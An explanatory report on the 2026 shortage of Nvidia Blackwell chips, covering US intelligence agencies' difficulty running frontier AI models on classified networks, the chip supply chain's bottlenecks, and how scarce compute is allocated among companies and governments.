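# The shortage of Nvidia Blackwell chips and government access to frontier AI

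## What was reported in May 2026, and the background needed to follow it

Large AI models run on specialised chips, and since 2025 many of the most capable American models have run on Blackwell, a family of chips designed and sold by the California company Nvidia. Demand for these chips has exceeded supply. On 22 May 2026 the New York Times reported that American spy agencies working on secret cloud networks were having trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, because those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip and the networks did not have enough of them. The agencies included the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Philadelphia Inquirer carried the full article under the title *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*.

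The reporters wrote "hampered", which is weaker than "cut off". The agencies already used AI for secret work, such as finding intercepted messages that analysts had overlooked. The NSA was still using a model that could run on older chips, made by Anthropic, a competitor of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI. Officials worried about falling behind. New models were using more computing power than many experts had expected a year or two earlier, and the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to catch up.

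The NSA faced a contractual obstacle as well as a shortage of chips. OpenAI's contract with the Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon and, since 2025, the Department of War) did not cover the NSA. Even with enough Grace Blackwells, the agency could not have used ChatGPT for secret work until it signed a separate deal with OpenAI.

### Accelerators, models and classified networks

An AI model needs an enormous number of multiplications and additions for every answer. Most of them do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once, called an accelerator, finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which does a few at a time. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, for "graphics processing units", because it first sold them for video games. The industry calls processing capacity "compute". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in May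 that American AI companies could not get enough of these chips (CNAS, 2026), so the spy agencies were not the only ones that wanted more.

Developers use accelerators for training and inference. Training builds the model: the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Nvidia says a leading model requires tens of thousands of GPUs working together, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, but the number needed grows with the number of users. It is higher still for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The agencies' problem in May 2026 was with inference. OpenAI had already trained the models elsewhere, and the agencies needed somewhere to run a copy.

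They wanted to run frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given date. A model can lose that status within a few months as better ones come out, and the hardware used for frontier models changes too. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and, by Nvidia's account, trained and ran it on a mixture of Blackwell and older machines. Two months later came GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, which OpenAI trained and served entirely on Blackwell machines. Nvidia says the later GPT-5.5 also runs on them. A model can run on a chip without needing it, so how far the newest models depend on Blackwell is a separate technical question.

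Nvidia releases new chips roughly once a year, in named generations. The three that matter here are, in order, Hopper, whose best-known chips are the H100 and H200, Blackwell, and Rubin. A Grace Blackwell superchip is a module that joins Blackwell accelerators to Grace, a general-purpose processor that Nvidia also designs. Customers mostly buy these modules already built into the NVL72 rack, a tall cabinet that holds 72 Blackwell accelerators and 36 Grace processors wired to work almost as one machine. Nvidia reports that these racks trained the largest model in an industry benchmark three times as fast as Hopper systems. Each rack needs a great deal of electricity and a liquid cooling system, so not every computer room can house one.

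A classified network is a government network for secret data, kept physically apart from the public internet. A question typed into ChatGPT normally travels over the internet to whichever commercial data centre has free accelerators. A CIA analyst working with secret material cannot use ChatGPT this way, because the question may itself be secret and the classified network has no outside connection. Someone has to copy the model onto the network and run it on machines already there.

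Getting a model onto a classified network usually takes more than one company. The agencies run their classified models mainly on cloud networks owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's computing arm. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's model Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which AWS supplied the secure cloud and the software company Palantir supplied the secure software. Government officials must also approve a building and a system before either may handle secret data, a step called accreditation. An analyst therefore can't use a Blackwell rack in an ordinary commercial data centre for secret work, even if the rack is idle.

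### How good the evidence is

The Times reporters relied on current and former American officials but did not name them, say how many there were, or identify their agencies. They cited these officials for the $9 billion request and for the worry in the White House and Congress about falling behind. The central sentence, on the agencies' trouble with ChatGPT and its need for Nvidia's superchip, has no attribution of its own. Reporters often omit attribution when they are confident of a fact, but readers then can't tell who the source was, or whether that person knew about the machines or only about the budget.

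The article quotes one former insider by name, Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's chief data scientist and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He said the intelligence agencies needed the best chips and models on a timeline that matched the threat. He was arguing for buying them, and his statement doesn't show that the agencies lacked them.

The White House declined to discuss the shortfall. Its spokesman, Steven Cheung, attacked the leak and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims", but did not identify anything in the article as false. His not doing so is only weak evidence that the article was accurate, since a White House would have reason to avoid the details of a secret budget request either way. AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment because the work was classified. The CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also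 declined, and Nvidia did not reply.

Better support comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who spoke openly and before the Times published. Earlier in May, he told a conference audience that "compute is a bottleneck". According to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*, he said that network use had grown fourfold during the war with Iran and that AI agents were handling 894 million tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). He said his biggest fear was less the enemy than the department failing to keep up with its own users, and he wanted more capacity at every level of classification. Stanley was speaking for the armed forces about compute in general, and he didn't mention Blackwell or ChatGPT. He was as worried about running out later as about existing shortages.

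In June President Trump ordered defence and intelligence chiefs to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), means that evidence for the gap does not depend on anonymous sources, but it does not confirm the cause. To close the gap, Trump told the chiefs to revise procurement procedures so that agencies can quickly adopt new models from several vendors. The next paragraph of the memorandum gives officials 90 days to plan for adequate access to advanced computing, including new high-security AI facilities, but the memorandum names no chip.

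In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced that it had passed a bill "significantly increasing funding" for intelligence agencies to get and use frontier models. This announcement didn't mention chips either. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the total request for the national intelligence programme, $81.9 billion, but puts the detailed amounts in a classified annex, so the public can't check the $9 billion against them.

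OpenAI did not speak to the reporters, but four days after the article appeared, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about a "strategic compute shortage" and said that the federal government had underinvested. OpenAI is well placed to know what its models run on, but the letter does not confirm the Times article. It cites the article as its evidence of urgency and adds no fact about the CIA's or the NSA's machines. OpenAI also stands to gain if the government buys more capacity for frontier models.

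The same goes for the press coverage that followed. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* credits The Information as well as the Times, but its account of the shortage has the same sums, superchip and White House decision about Anthropic as the Times report, so it may not be an independent source. Some details also changed in the retelling. The Times traced the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic to a demand to use the company's technology for "any lawful use", while The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* attributed the blacklisting to Anthropic's corporate structure and foreign investment ties. Neither outlet mentioned that the NSA had no contract with OpenAI.

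All this makes it reasonable to believe that the government was short of compute for secret work in the spring of 2026, or expected to be very soon. The Times is the only source for the narrower claim that the newest ChatGPT models needed Grace Blackwell chips and that the classified networks had too few of them. That claim fits what Nvidia has published about where OpenAI runs its models, and nobody involved has denied it.

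### Too few chips, too few secure buildings, or too little money

The episode is commonly described as a "chip shortage". The Next Web explained it by saying that the government "cannot secure enough physical chips". Parts of the Times article support that explanation, but the article also supports two others, and they would call for different remedies.

The reporters wrote that the AI industry was struggling to meet worldwide demand for the best chips. The shortage affected commercial firms too. Anthropic had suffered outages and had at times rationed its service at peak hours. If chip supply is the main constraint, the agencies could have a secure hall with power and cooling but no racks to put in it, because Nvidia could not deliver them. Extra money would then help only by moving the agencies up the queue.

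The article reported that even if the money came immediately, the agencies would face a significant delay while AWS and other providers built classified data centres for Grace Blackwells. Companies could not quickly convert commercial data centres to classified use. On this reading, the agencies might be able to buy the racks before they had anywhere lawful to install them.

The reporters wrote that the shortage was especially acute for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies because they had not set aside enough money in past years. Congress had yet to approve the $9 billion. Meanwhile, the administration was reprogramming $800 million, which means moving money that Congress had already approved for other purposes. If money was the limit, the suppliers were willing to sell but the agencies had not budgeted in time to pay them.

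These limits can all exist at once, and the article does not distinguish between them. The clearest example is its sentence about past budgets, which attributes a shortage of chips to a shortage of money, then says the money should have been spent on "adequate facilities", which are buildings. The article also describes the $9 billion first as a request to acquire chips, and a few paragraphs later as partly for infrastructure to support them. The limits also make one another worse, since an agency that budgets late starts building late, and may then have to wait for chips behind customers who ordered a year earlier.

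How much each one mattered is unclear from the May article. In a post last updated in February 2026, Nvidia called Blackwell "widely available" from the leading cloud companies and named AWS among those already renting it out. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, and buyers may still face a long wait for a chip that is on the market. But the post does mean that AWS, which hosts most of the agencies' classified models, already had Blackwells in its commercial data centres months before the Times article, and this complicates the simplest version of the chip explanation. Whether AWS could have bought more for its classified data centres, and how soon, depends first on how many the factories can produce.

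## How Blackwell chips are made and where supply runs short

Each of the 72 Blackwell accelerators in an NVL72 rack consists of two large pieces of silicon with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them, so one rack needs 144 pieces of silicon and 576 memory stacks. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it relies on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the silicon and join it to the memory, on three other companies for the memory, and on contract manufacturers to build the racks. The customer then needs a building with enough power and cooling. A delay at any of these steps holds up the finished machine, and the step with the worst delay has changed several times since 2023.

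### From silicon wafer to working rack

TSMC prints circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts it into separate chips, called dies. The finest printing requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips at roughly 90%. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, mainly because it needs clean rooms to keep out dust, a speck of which can ruin a chip.

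CNAS counted finished wafers among the tightest limits on AI chips in 2026. TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more capacity from Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January that wafers were the bottleneck, and in April that supply would not catch up with demand until 2027. Most of the detailed evidence concerns TSMC's 3-nanometre manufacturing process, which ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at 100% or more by the end of the year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. Blackwell uses an older process, which TSMC calls 4NP. The wafer shortage therefore affected Rubin and Google's newest chips most, and its effect on Blackwell is less clear.

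High-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. More than 20 significant companies made computer memory in the 1990s, but repeated cycles of overbuilding and collapse bankrupted most of them. The survivors make high-bandwidth memory by stacking ordinary memory dies, which uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory. New memory factories take years to build, and the industry cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when it was losing money.

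There is good evidence that a shortage of memory limited the supply of AI chips in 2026. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, named memory as the bottleneck in March. A Micron executive had already called the gap between demand and supply the worst in his 25 years in the industry. Prices support these claims, even though sellers gain from talk of scarcity. CNAS reports that the prices of some types of ordinary memory rose by more than 600% during 2025. Blackwell has added to the demand for memory. The first Grace Blackwell rack, the GB200, carries 13.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and its successor, the GB300, carries 20.7 terabytes for the same number of accelerators.

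The memory stacks then go to TSMC, which mounts them next to the dies on a common base. This step is called advanced packaging, and nearly every major AI chip goes through TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but trade estimates collected by the research group Epoch AI suggest that it could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC can evidently expand packaging much faster than it can build a wafer factory.

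Because of that expansion, packaging was less of a constraint by 2026 than in 2023, when it was the main one. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis described it as "tight but easing". But analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 output from four million AI chips to three million, reportedly because Google could not get enough packaging. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) also described memory and packaging bottlenecks as still growing in June.

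Memory is the safest answer to what limited Blackwell production, because Epoch AI and CNAS both put it near the top. They disagree about packaging and silicon. Epoch AI studied 2025 and concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits, because Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced silicon. CNAS, writing in May 2026, put silicon and memory first. Timing explains part of the difference. In 2025 AI companies could still get more silicon by outbidding phone makers, and CNAS thinks they now have much less room to do so. The 12% share also doesn't prove that the rest of the silicon was available, because TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple.

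Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, assemble the finished accelerators into racks. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron are among the largest. They mount the accelerators on boards with Grace processors and add the network connections and cooling pipes. They can usually add an assembly line in months because the work doesn't require clean rooms like a chip factory's. CNAS collected sixteen public statements about shortages that industry executives made between October 2025 and April 2026, and none mentions rack assembly.

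The last step is installing the chips in a data centre with enough power. An AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The accelerators in one rack therefore need around 72 kilowatts, and the processors, networking and cooling need more. Many companies build data centres, so no single supplier controls this step, but a large new connection to the electricity grid can take years.

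Power was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that the bottleneck went back and forth and was "again" chips. Epoch AI calculates that the record computing capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, though a few giant sites are little evidence of how fast everyone else can build. In spring 2026, Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, which covered the strain on chatbots, reported that investors and developers were worried that demand would outgrow the industry's ability to build and power data centres.

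A shortage of power can also lead to a shortage of chips. Companies that expect to be short of electricity order fewer chips. Chipmakers then have less reason to expand production, so there may be too few chips when the power becomes available.

### The 2024 design flaw and the ramp-up

Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, and in August told investors that it had changed one of the masks, the stencils for printing circuits, to raise the share of usable chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, later said the problem was a design flaw and entirely Nvidia's fault. The Information reported in late 2024 that Blackwell racks were overheating, and in May 2025 the Financial Times reported that suppliers had dealt with leaking cooling systems and faulty connections between chips.

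Sales then rose quickly. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $36 billion on GB200 and GB300 chips in the third quarter of 2025 and about $48 billion in the fourth. By then spending on the older H100 and H200 had fallen to $0.6 billion. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks, assuming every chip went into a rack of 72. The early faults help explain why Blackwells were scarce at the beginning of 2025, but not why they were scarce in May 2026, when Nvidia had sold close to 50,000 racks' worth.

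### Output, prices and delivery times

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026). Growth was faster in 2023, at around sixfold, when Nvidia's H100 was new and companies were rushing to respond to ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may come from a lull between chip generations.

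The estimate covers new sales, so it is not the growth rate of all the chips in use. It also converts different companies' chips into H100s based on their peak speed at 8-bit calculations, so a chip that does 2.3 times as many per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI infers the number of chips from company revenues and estimated prices because Nvidia does not report sales for each chip model.

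The estimate also doesn't measure Blackwell supply, because it includes chips from Nvidia's rivals. For example, Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and that their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. This helps an agency that needs Grace Blackwell racks only if Google's chips draw other customers away from Nvidia.

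Nvidia also reported rapid growth, with revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Nvidia forecast nearly $130 billion for the following quarter, according to Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. Revenue is an imperfect guide to output because it also rises when Nvidia charges more per chip.

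Nvidia has been booking supply far ahead. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company's commitments had reached $390 billion, or $540 billion counting all its promises to suppliers and customers. Nvidia's profit margin implies that it spent about $29 billion producing what it sold in the quarter. If the whole $390 billion were for production, it would cover more than three years at that rate, and less if output keeps growing. Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November, told investors that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

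Rental prices are better evidence of a shortage than sales are, because high sales could mean that everyone is getting the chips they want. The price of renting a particular chip normally falls as better ones appear. But CNAS found that the H100, which dates from 2023, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. Customers would be unlikely to pay more for an old chip if they could easily get a new one. Newer chips also became more expensive to rent. According to an index from the data firm Silicon Data, the hourly price of a B200, a Blackwell accelerator, rose from about $4.40 in January to more than $5.04 in mid-March. Nvidia said in February that Blackwell was "widely available", which may have been true even though rental prices were rising.

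Even a buyer at the front of the queue has to wait nearly half a year from the making of the dies to a working system. TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before Nvidia ships the finished chip, and packages them about 8 weeks before shipment. The largest cloud companies then needed about two months to bring Grace Blackwell systems into production, based on Kerravala's report that Rubin took them about a month, half as long. If an agency had received its money in May 2026 and TSMC had started on its chips the same day, the racks would have been ready around November. A cloud company could have shortened the wait by handing over racks it already had.

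Most buyers also wait in a queue, and how long they wait depends on their contracts. Long-term agreements reserve much of the capacity for memory and advanced silicon, and CNAS notes that a latecomer may be unable to get more at any price.

### How supply can grow this fast and still fall short

Demand has probably been growing faster than supply, but estimates Epoch AI made in May 2026 suggested there was ample spare capacity. It estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for requests of moderate length if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large model that anyone can download. Its estimates of demand ranged from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

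Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold. Starting from 20 billion tokens of supply and 4 billion of demand, supply after one year would be 68 billion and demand 40 billion. After two years there would be a shortage, with supply at 231 billion and demand at 400 billion.

For long requests there may be no surplus. AI agents often must read a lot of material before each step, so the chips spend much more of their time processing this input. With 128,000 tokens of input per request, Epoch AI's estimate of supply drops from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million, which is within the range for demand. Much of the work an intelligence agency might want from an agent, such as going through large collections of documents, would involve long requests like these.

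These figures are rough, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The tenfold growth rate is based partly on the total number of tokens that Google and other companies process. Many of those tokens come from small models that don't need the best chips, so the rate may overstate the growth in demand for Blackwells. Supply has also grown faster than computing power alone suggests. In November Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Even 4.6-fold is less than half of the estimated growth in demand.

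Chipmakers could not have matched that growth even with a year's warning, and they had reasons to be careful. During the pandemic, customers who feared a shortage ordered the same chips twice. Manufacturers expanded to meet the orders, found that much of the demand was not real, and lost money. Wei has said he is "very nervous" about whether demand for AI will last. To have more factories in 2026, TSMC and the big memory makers would have had to start building in 2023 and 2024. They invested less in those years than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off the boom. Demand can grow much faster than chipmakers can build factories. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026.

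Spending has since risen, but much of it will take time to produce anything. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated capital spending at about $600 billion for the big technology companies and around $1 trillion for the whole supply chain. He said only a portion was for computing that would come online that year.

The supply of computing power could still grow 2.5-fold a year because much of the increase needed no new factories. Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. At that pace, 2.5 times the computing power takes only about 1.6 times as many chips. AI companies also took over capacity from other industries by outbidding phone and computer makers. Analysts expected the resulting memory shortages and price rises to shrink the phone market by 13% and the personal computer market by 11% in 2026.

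The AI industry can grow by outbidding other industries only while those industries still have supply left to give up. In 2025, four companies already used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and AI now also accounts for most of the demand for ordinary working memory. Further growth will depend much more on new factories and better chips.

### Rubin and the memory shortage in late 2026

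Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, its first with recorded sales. Nvidia's total revenue rose from $96.2 billion to $115.8 billion that quarter, so revenue excluding Rubin stayed at about $96 billion. Blackwell accounts for most of that, so its sales had probably stopped growing but had not collapsed. Customers may have begun to prefer Rubin, or Nvidia may have been unable to get enough parts to make more of both at once, and the revenue figures are consistent with either explanation.

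Rubin and Blackwell both need high-bandwidth memory from the same three companies, the same kind of packaging from TSMC, and sites with power and liquid cooling. They do not compete for die production, because TSMC makes Blackwell's dies on an older process and Rubin's on its 3-nanometre process, where Nvidia competes with Google for scarce capacity. Nvidia can also move capacity between generations. In March 2026, when uncertainty over export rules held up sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia switched the TSMC capacity it had set aside for that chip to Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and others had placed firm orders. It could do the same with Blackwell's capacity if customers offered more for Rubin.

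Rubin could still make Blackwells easier to get. A cloud company that moves its most demanding work to Rubin can rent its Blackwell racks to someone else. Buyers who can use a commercial data centre would benefit sooner than those who need racks inside a secure one. The benefit also depends on demand leaving some machines free, which can take years, as the H100's rental price in spring 2026 shows. Blackwell had largely replaced the H100 in new sales by the end of 2025, yet customers were still competing for H100s months later.

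Memory is the constraint least likely to ease soon. Each generation of AI chips uses more of it, so Rubin adds to demand even if Nvidia sells no more chips than before. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the shortage could last until 2030, three years later than Wei's date for silicon. Both men's companies sell the scarce products, and Kwak has an interest in customers signing long contracts. Nvidia, which has to buy the memory, still expects its revenue to rise by about 75% in the financial year that starts in early 2027. Its costs are also rising, and Shilov reports that it has revised its pricing for that year, so agencies that delay buying may pay more.

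## Who gets the chips when there are too few

Nvidia and the big cloud companies promise much of their capacity to large customers months or years ahead, so later buyers are left with what remains. A few technology companies place most of these early orders. When American agencies wanted more Grace Blackwells in the spring of 2026, they were competing with customers who had ordered earlier and spent far more.

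### Advance orders, long contracts and the seller's choices

Large cloud companies usually commit to buying chips well before Nvidia can deliver them. Some customers also pay part of the price in advance, which gives the supplier cash to expand and makes the order harder to abandon. Nvidia's competitors sell this way too. *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in April that some of the company's own AI chips were largely sold out years ahead.

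AI developers mostly reserve computing power from cloud companies. By May 2026 Anthropic had an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, nearly 1 gigawatt of it due by the end of the year. One gigawatt could power roughly 800,000 American homes. Anthropic also had an agreement with Google and Broadcom for 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027, and a deal that included $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud. Such contracts let cloud companies order chips knowing that someone will pay for them, but they can also leave a data centre with little capacity to rent out by the time it opens.

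Price alone doesn't decide who gets chips, because Nvidia can choose its customers. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Nvidia imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on overseas cloud companies that rent out its chips. Chinese customers were willing to pay high prices, since the black-market price of a rack of B300s, a type of Blackwell accelerator, had reached $2.8 million. Nvidia had political reasons to limit their access, and it could also favour American agencies for political reasons.

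### Who holds the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, Google alone held about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that came from chips it designs itself. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia, so they compete more directly for Blackwells. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed getting about half of its data-centre revenue from its four or five largest customers.

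AI developers often use chips that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta divide their own between their AI laboratories and other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power, in H100-equivalents, five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Estimated use (millions of H100s) | 90% range (millions) | Main owners of the machines |
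|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.7 | SpaceX |

These estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers worldwide had sold roughly 20 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of them were running, because customers need time to install them. If installation took three months, about 16 million were in use and the five developers had 38% of them. If it took six months, about 12 million were in use and the five developers had about half.

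Much of the remainder was already committed. Meta and Google use large numbers of accelerators to choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see, and other AI companies rent a lot of capacity.

Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the 29% held outside the five biggest owners. That share includes the chips of Chinese companies, SpaceX and "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of data centres in operation. Startups, universities, ordinary businesses and governments own some of the rest, probably a small part. They can also rent chips from the big cloud companies, but eWeek reported in June that shortages were affecting businesses' access to GPUs and the prices that clouds charged.

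Latecomers may find it even harder to get chips if the biggest AI developers keep growing faster than the rest. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and both growth rates continue. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. This is not a forecast, since sustaining that growth would take enormous sums. But Epoch AI already considers the two companies the most likely cause of a rise of about 30% in hourly GPU prices in early 2026.

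### Rationing inside the AI industry

Even Nvidia's own researchers have been short of GPUs. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads its applied deep learning research, told Goldman in April that his team's main complaint was that they wanted more. He described the response to his requests: "Jensen will say, 'I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold.'" Researchers nearly always want more computing power, so the complaint alone is weak evidence of a shortage, but the reply means that Nvidia was putting customers' orders ahead of its own research. Catanzaro's team responded by making its Nemotron models more efficient, and got more resources as colleagues came to see the project as important to the company.

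OpenAI has had similar trouble dividing chips among its teams. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the job as "pain and suffering".

Anthropic rationed Claude by time of day. From 13 to 28 March 2026, it doubled the usage allowance of most customers outside 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern Time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Before the promotion ended, the company tightened the limits on Claude use per session at peak times. A member of its technical staff expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, according to The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026). Anthropic left the weekly limits unchanged, so it was mainly moving demand to quieter hours.

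Anthropic relaxed these restrictions after renting Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that SpaceX had been using for its own AI. The deal gave it access to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month. Anthropic then stopped reducing usage limits at peak hours for individual subscribers to Claude Code, its programming tool, and doubled their five-hour limits. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, possibly well above the usual price.

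A rich customer can skip the wait for new chips by renting machines that are already running. An agency with classified work can't do the same, because it needs machines on an accredited network.

The commercial shortage may have started to ease late in the year. In November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. In December brokers said that some AI startups had committed to renting more servers than they needed, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Brokers are likely to notice spare capacity first, but they see an unrepresentative part of the market, because companies using all their servers have no reason to call them. If the excess lasts, buying late will cost less than it did in the spring.

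### Where the American government stands in the queue

Federal agencies are badly placed to make the early commitments that suppliers reward. Officials begin preparing a budget more than a year before the fiscal year starts, and Congress often passes it late. Agencies generally can't commit money in a contract before Congress has approved it. Anthropic, by contrast, could sign in the spring of 2026 for capacity that would not begin to arrive until 2027.

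The speed of AI development makes this worse. A new frontier model can be released and surpassed within a single budget cycle, so an agency has to request money for machines before it knows which models it will want to run. If it waits until a model proves useful, it joins the queue behind companies that ordered because they expected growth. The White House's late request for $9 billion fits that pattern.

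The government is an enormous customer with unusual legal powers, which could still put it near the front of the queue, but its size helps less than one might expect. If Nvidia's four or five largest customers still provide half of its data-centre revenue, each spent an average of roughly $11 billion to $13 billion in the quarter to October 2026. The agencies' whole $9 billion request, part of which was for buildings, is less than that average and less than Anthropic's maximum annual payment for the Colossus sites.

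But the agencies could get chips through Amazon. They run most of their classified models on AWS, and Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips. In his April letter to shareholders, Jassy defended a planned investment of about $200 billion, so $9 billion would be less than 5% of Amazon's spending. If a paying agency had a secure building ready, Amazon could probably supply the racks by giving a commercial customer slightly fewer. Amazon would have to choose to do that, though, and the commercial customer might be offering a longer contract.

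Other public buyers have managed to get chips. Epoch AI points out that America's national laboratories run large GPU clusters. Nvidia made about 15% of its AI sales in 2025 to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support for national reasons. Companies appear to own most of these projects, which may be part of why they can order earlier than a ministry could. These examples suggest that being a government puts a buyer at a disadvantage mainly by delaying its orders.

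Existing laws let the government require a supplier to fill government orders first, but so far their use for AI chips has mostly just been proposed. The government has gone further in controlling models. In June 2026 it set up a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release, and it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already on sale. Such powers may let officials see a new model early, but they don't provide a secure facility with the hardware to run it.

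On balance, the queue for chips explains a delay of months better than it explains a lasting shortage. The agencies needed only a small share of the world's supply, and they had access to a supplier that buys on a huge scale. In May they lacked approved funding, and perhaps somewhere to put the machines.

### Allied governments and the order of 12 June

Other governments depend on the United States for much more than chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Most allied countries use American chips, often in data centres that American cloud companies own, to run models that American companies control, so Washington can interfere at any of these points.

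In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have given 18 close allies preferential access to chips and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. Several other allies were in the capped group and objected. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, and did not replace it.

Companies' commercial decisions can also leave an ally with less computing power than it expected. Goldman noted that in April 2026 OpenAI paused a large data-centre project in Britain, citing energy costs. Anthropic plans to add capacity in Europe and Asia through Amazon, and says it will choose democratic countries with suitable laws and secure supply chains.

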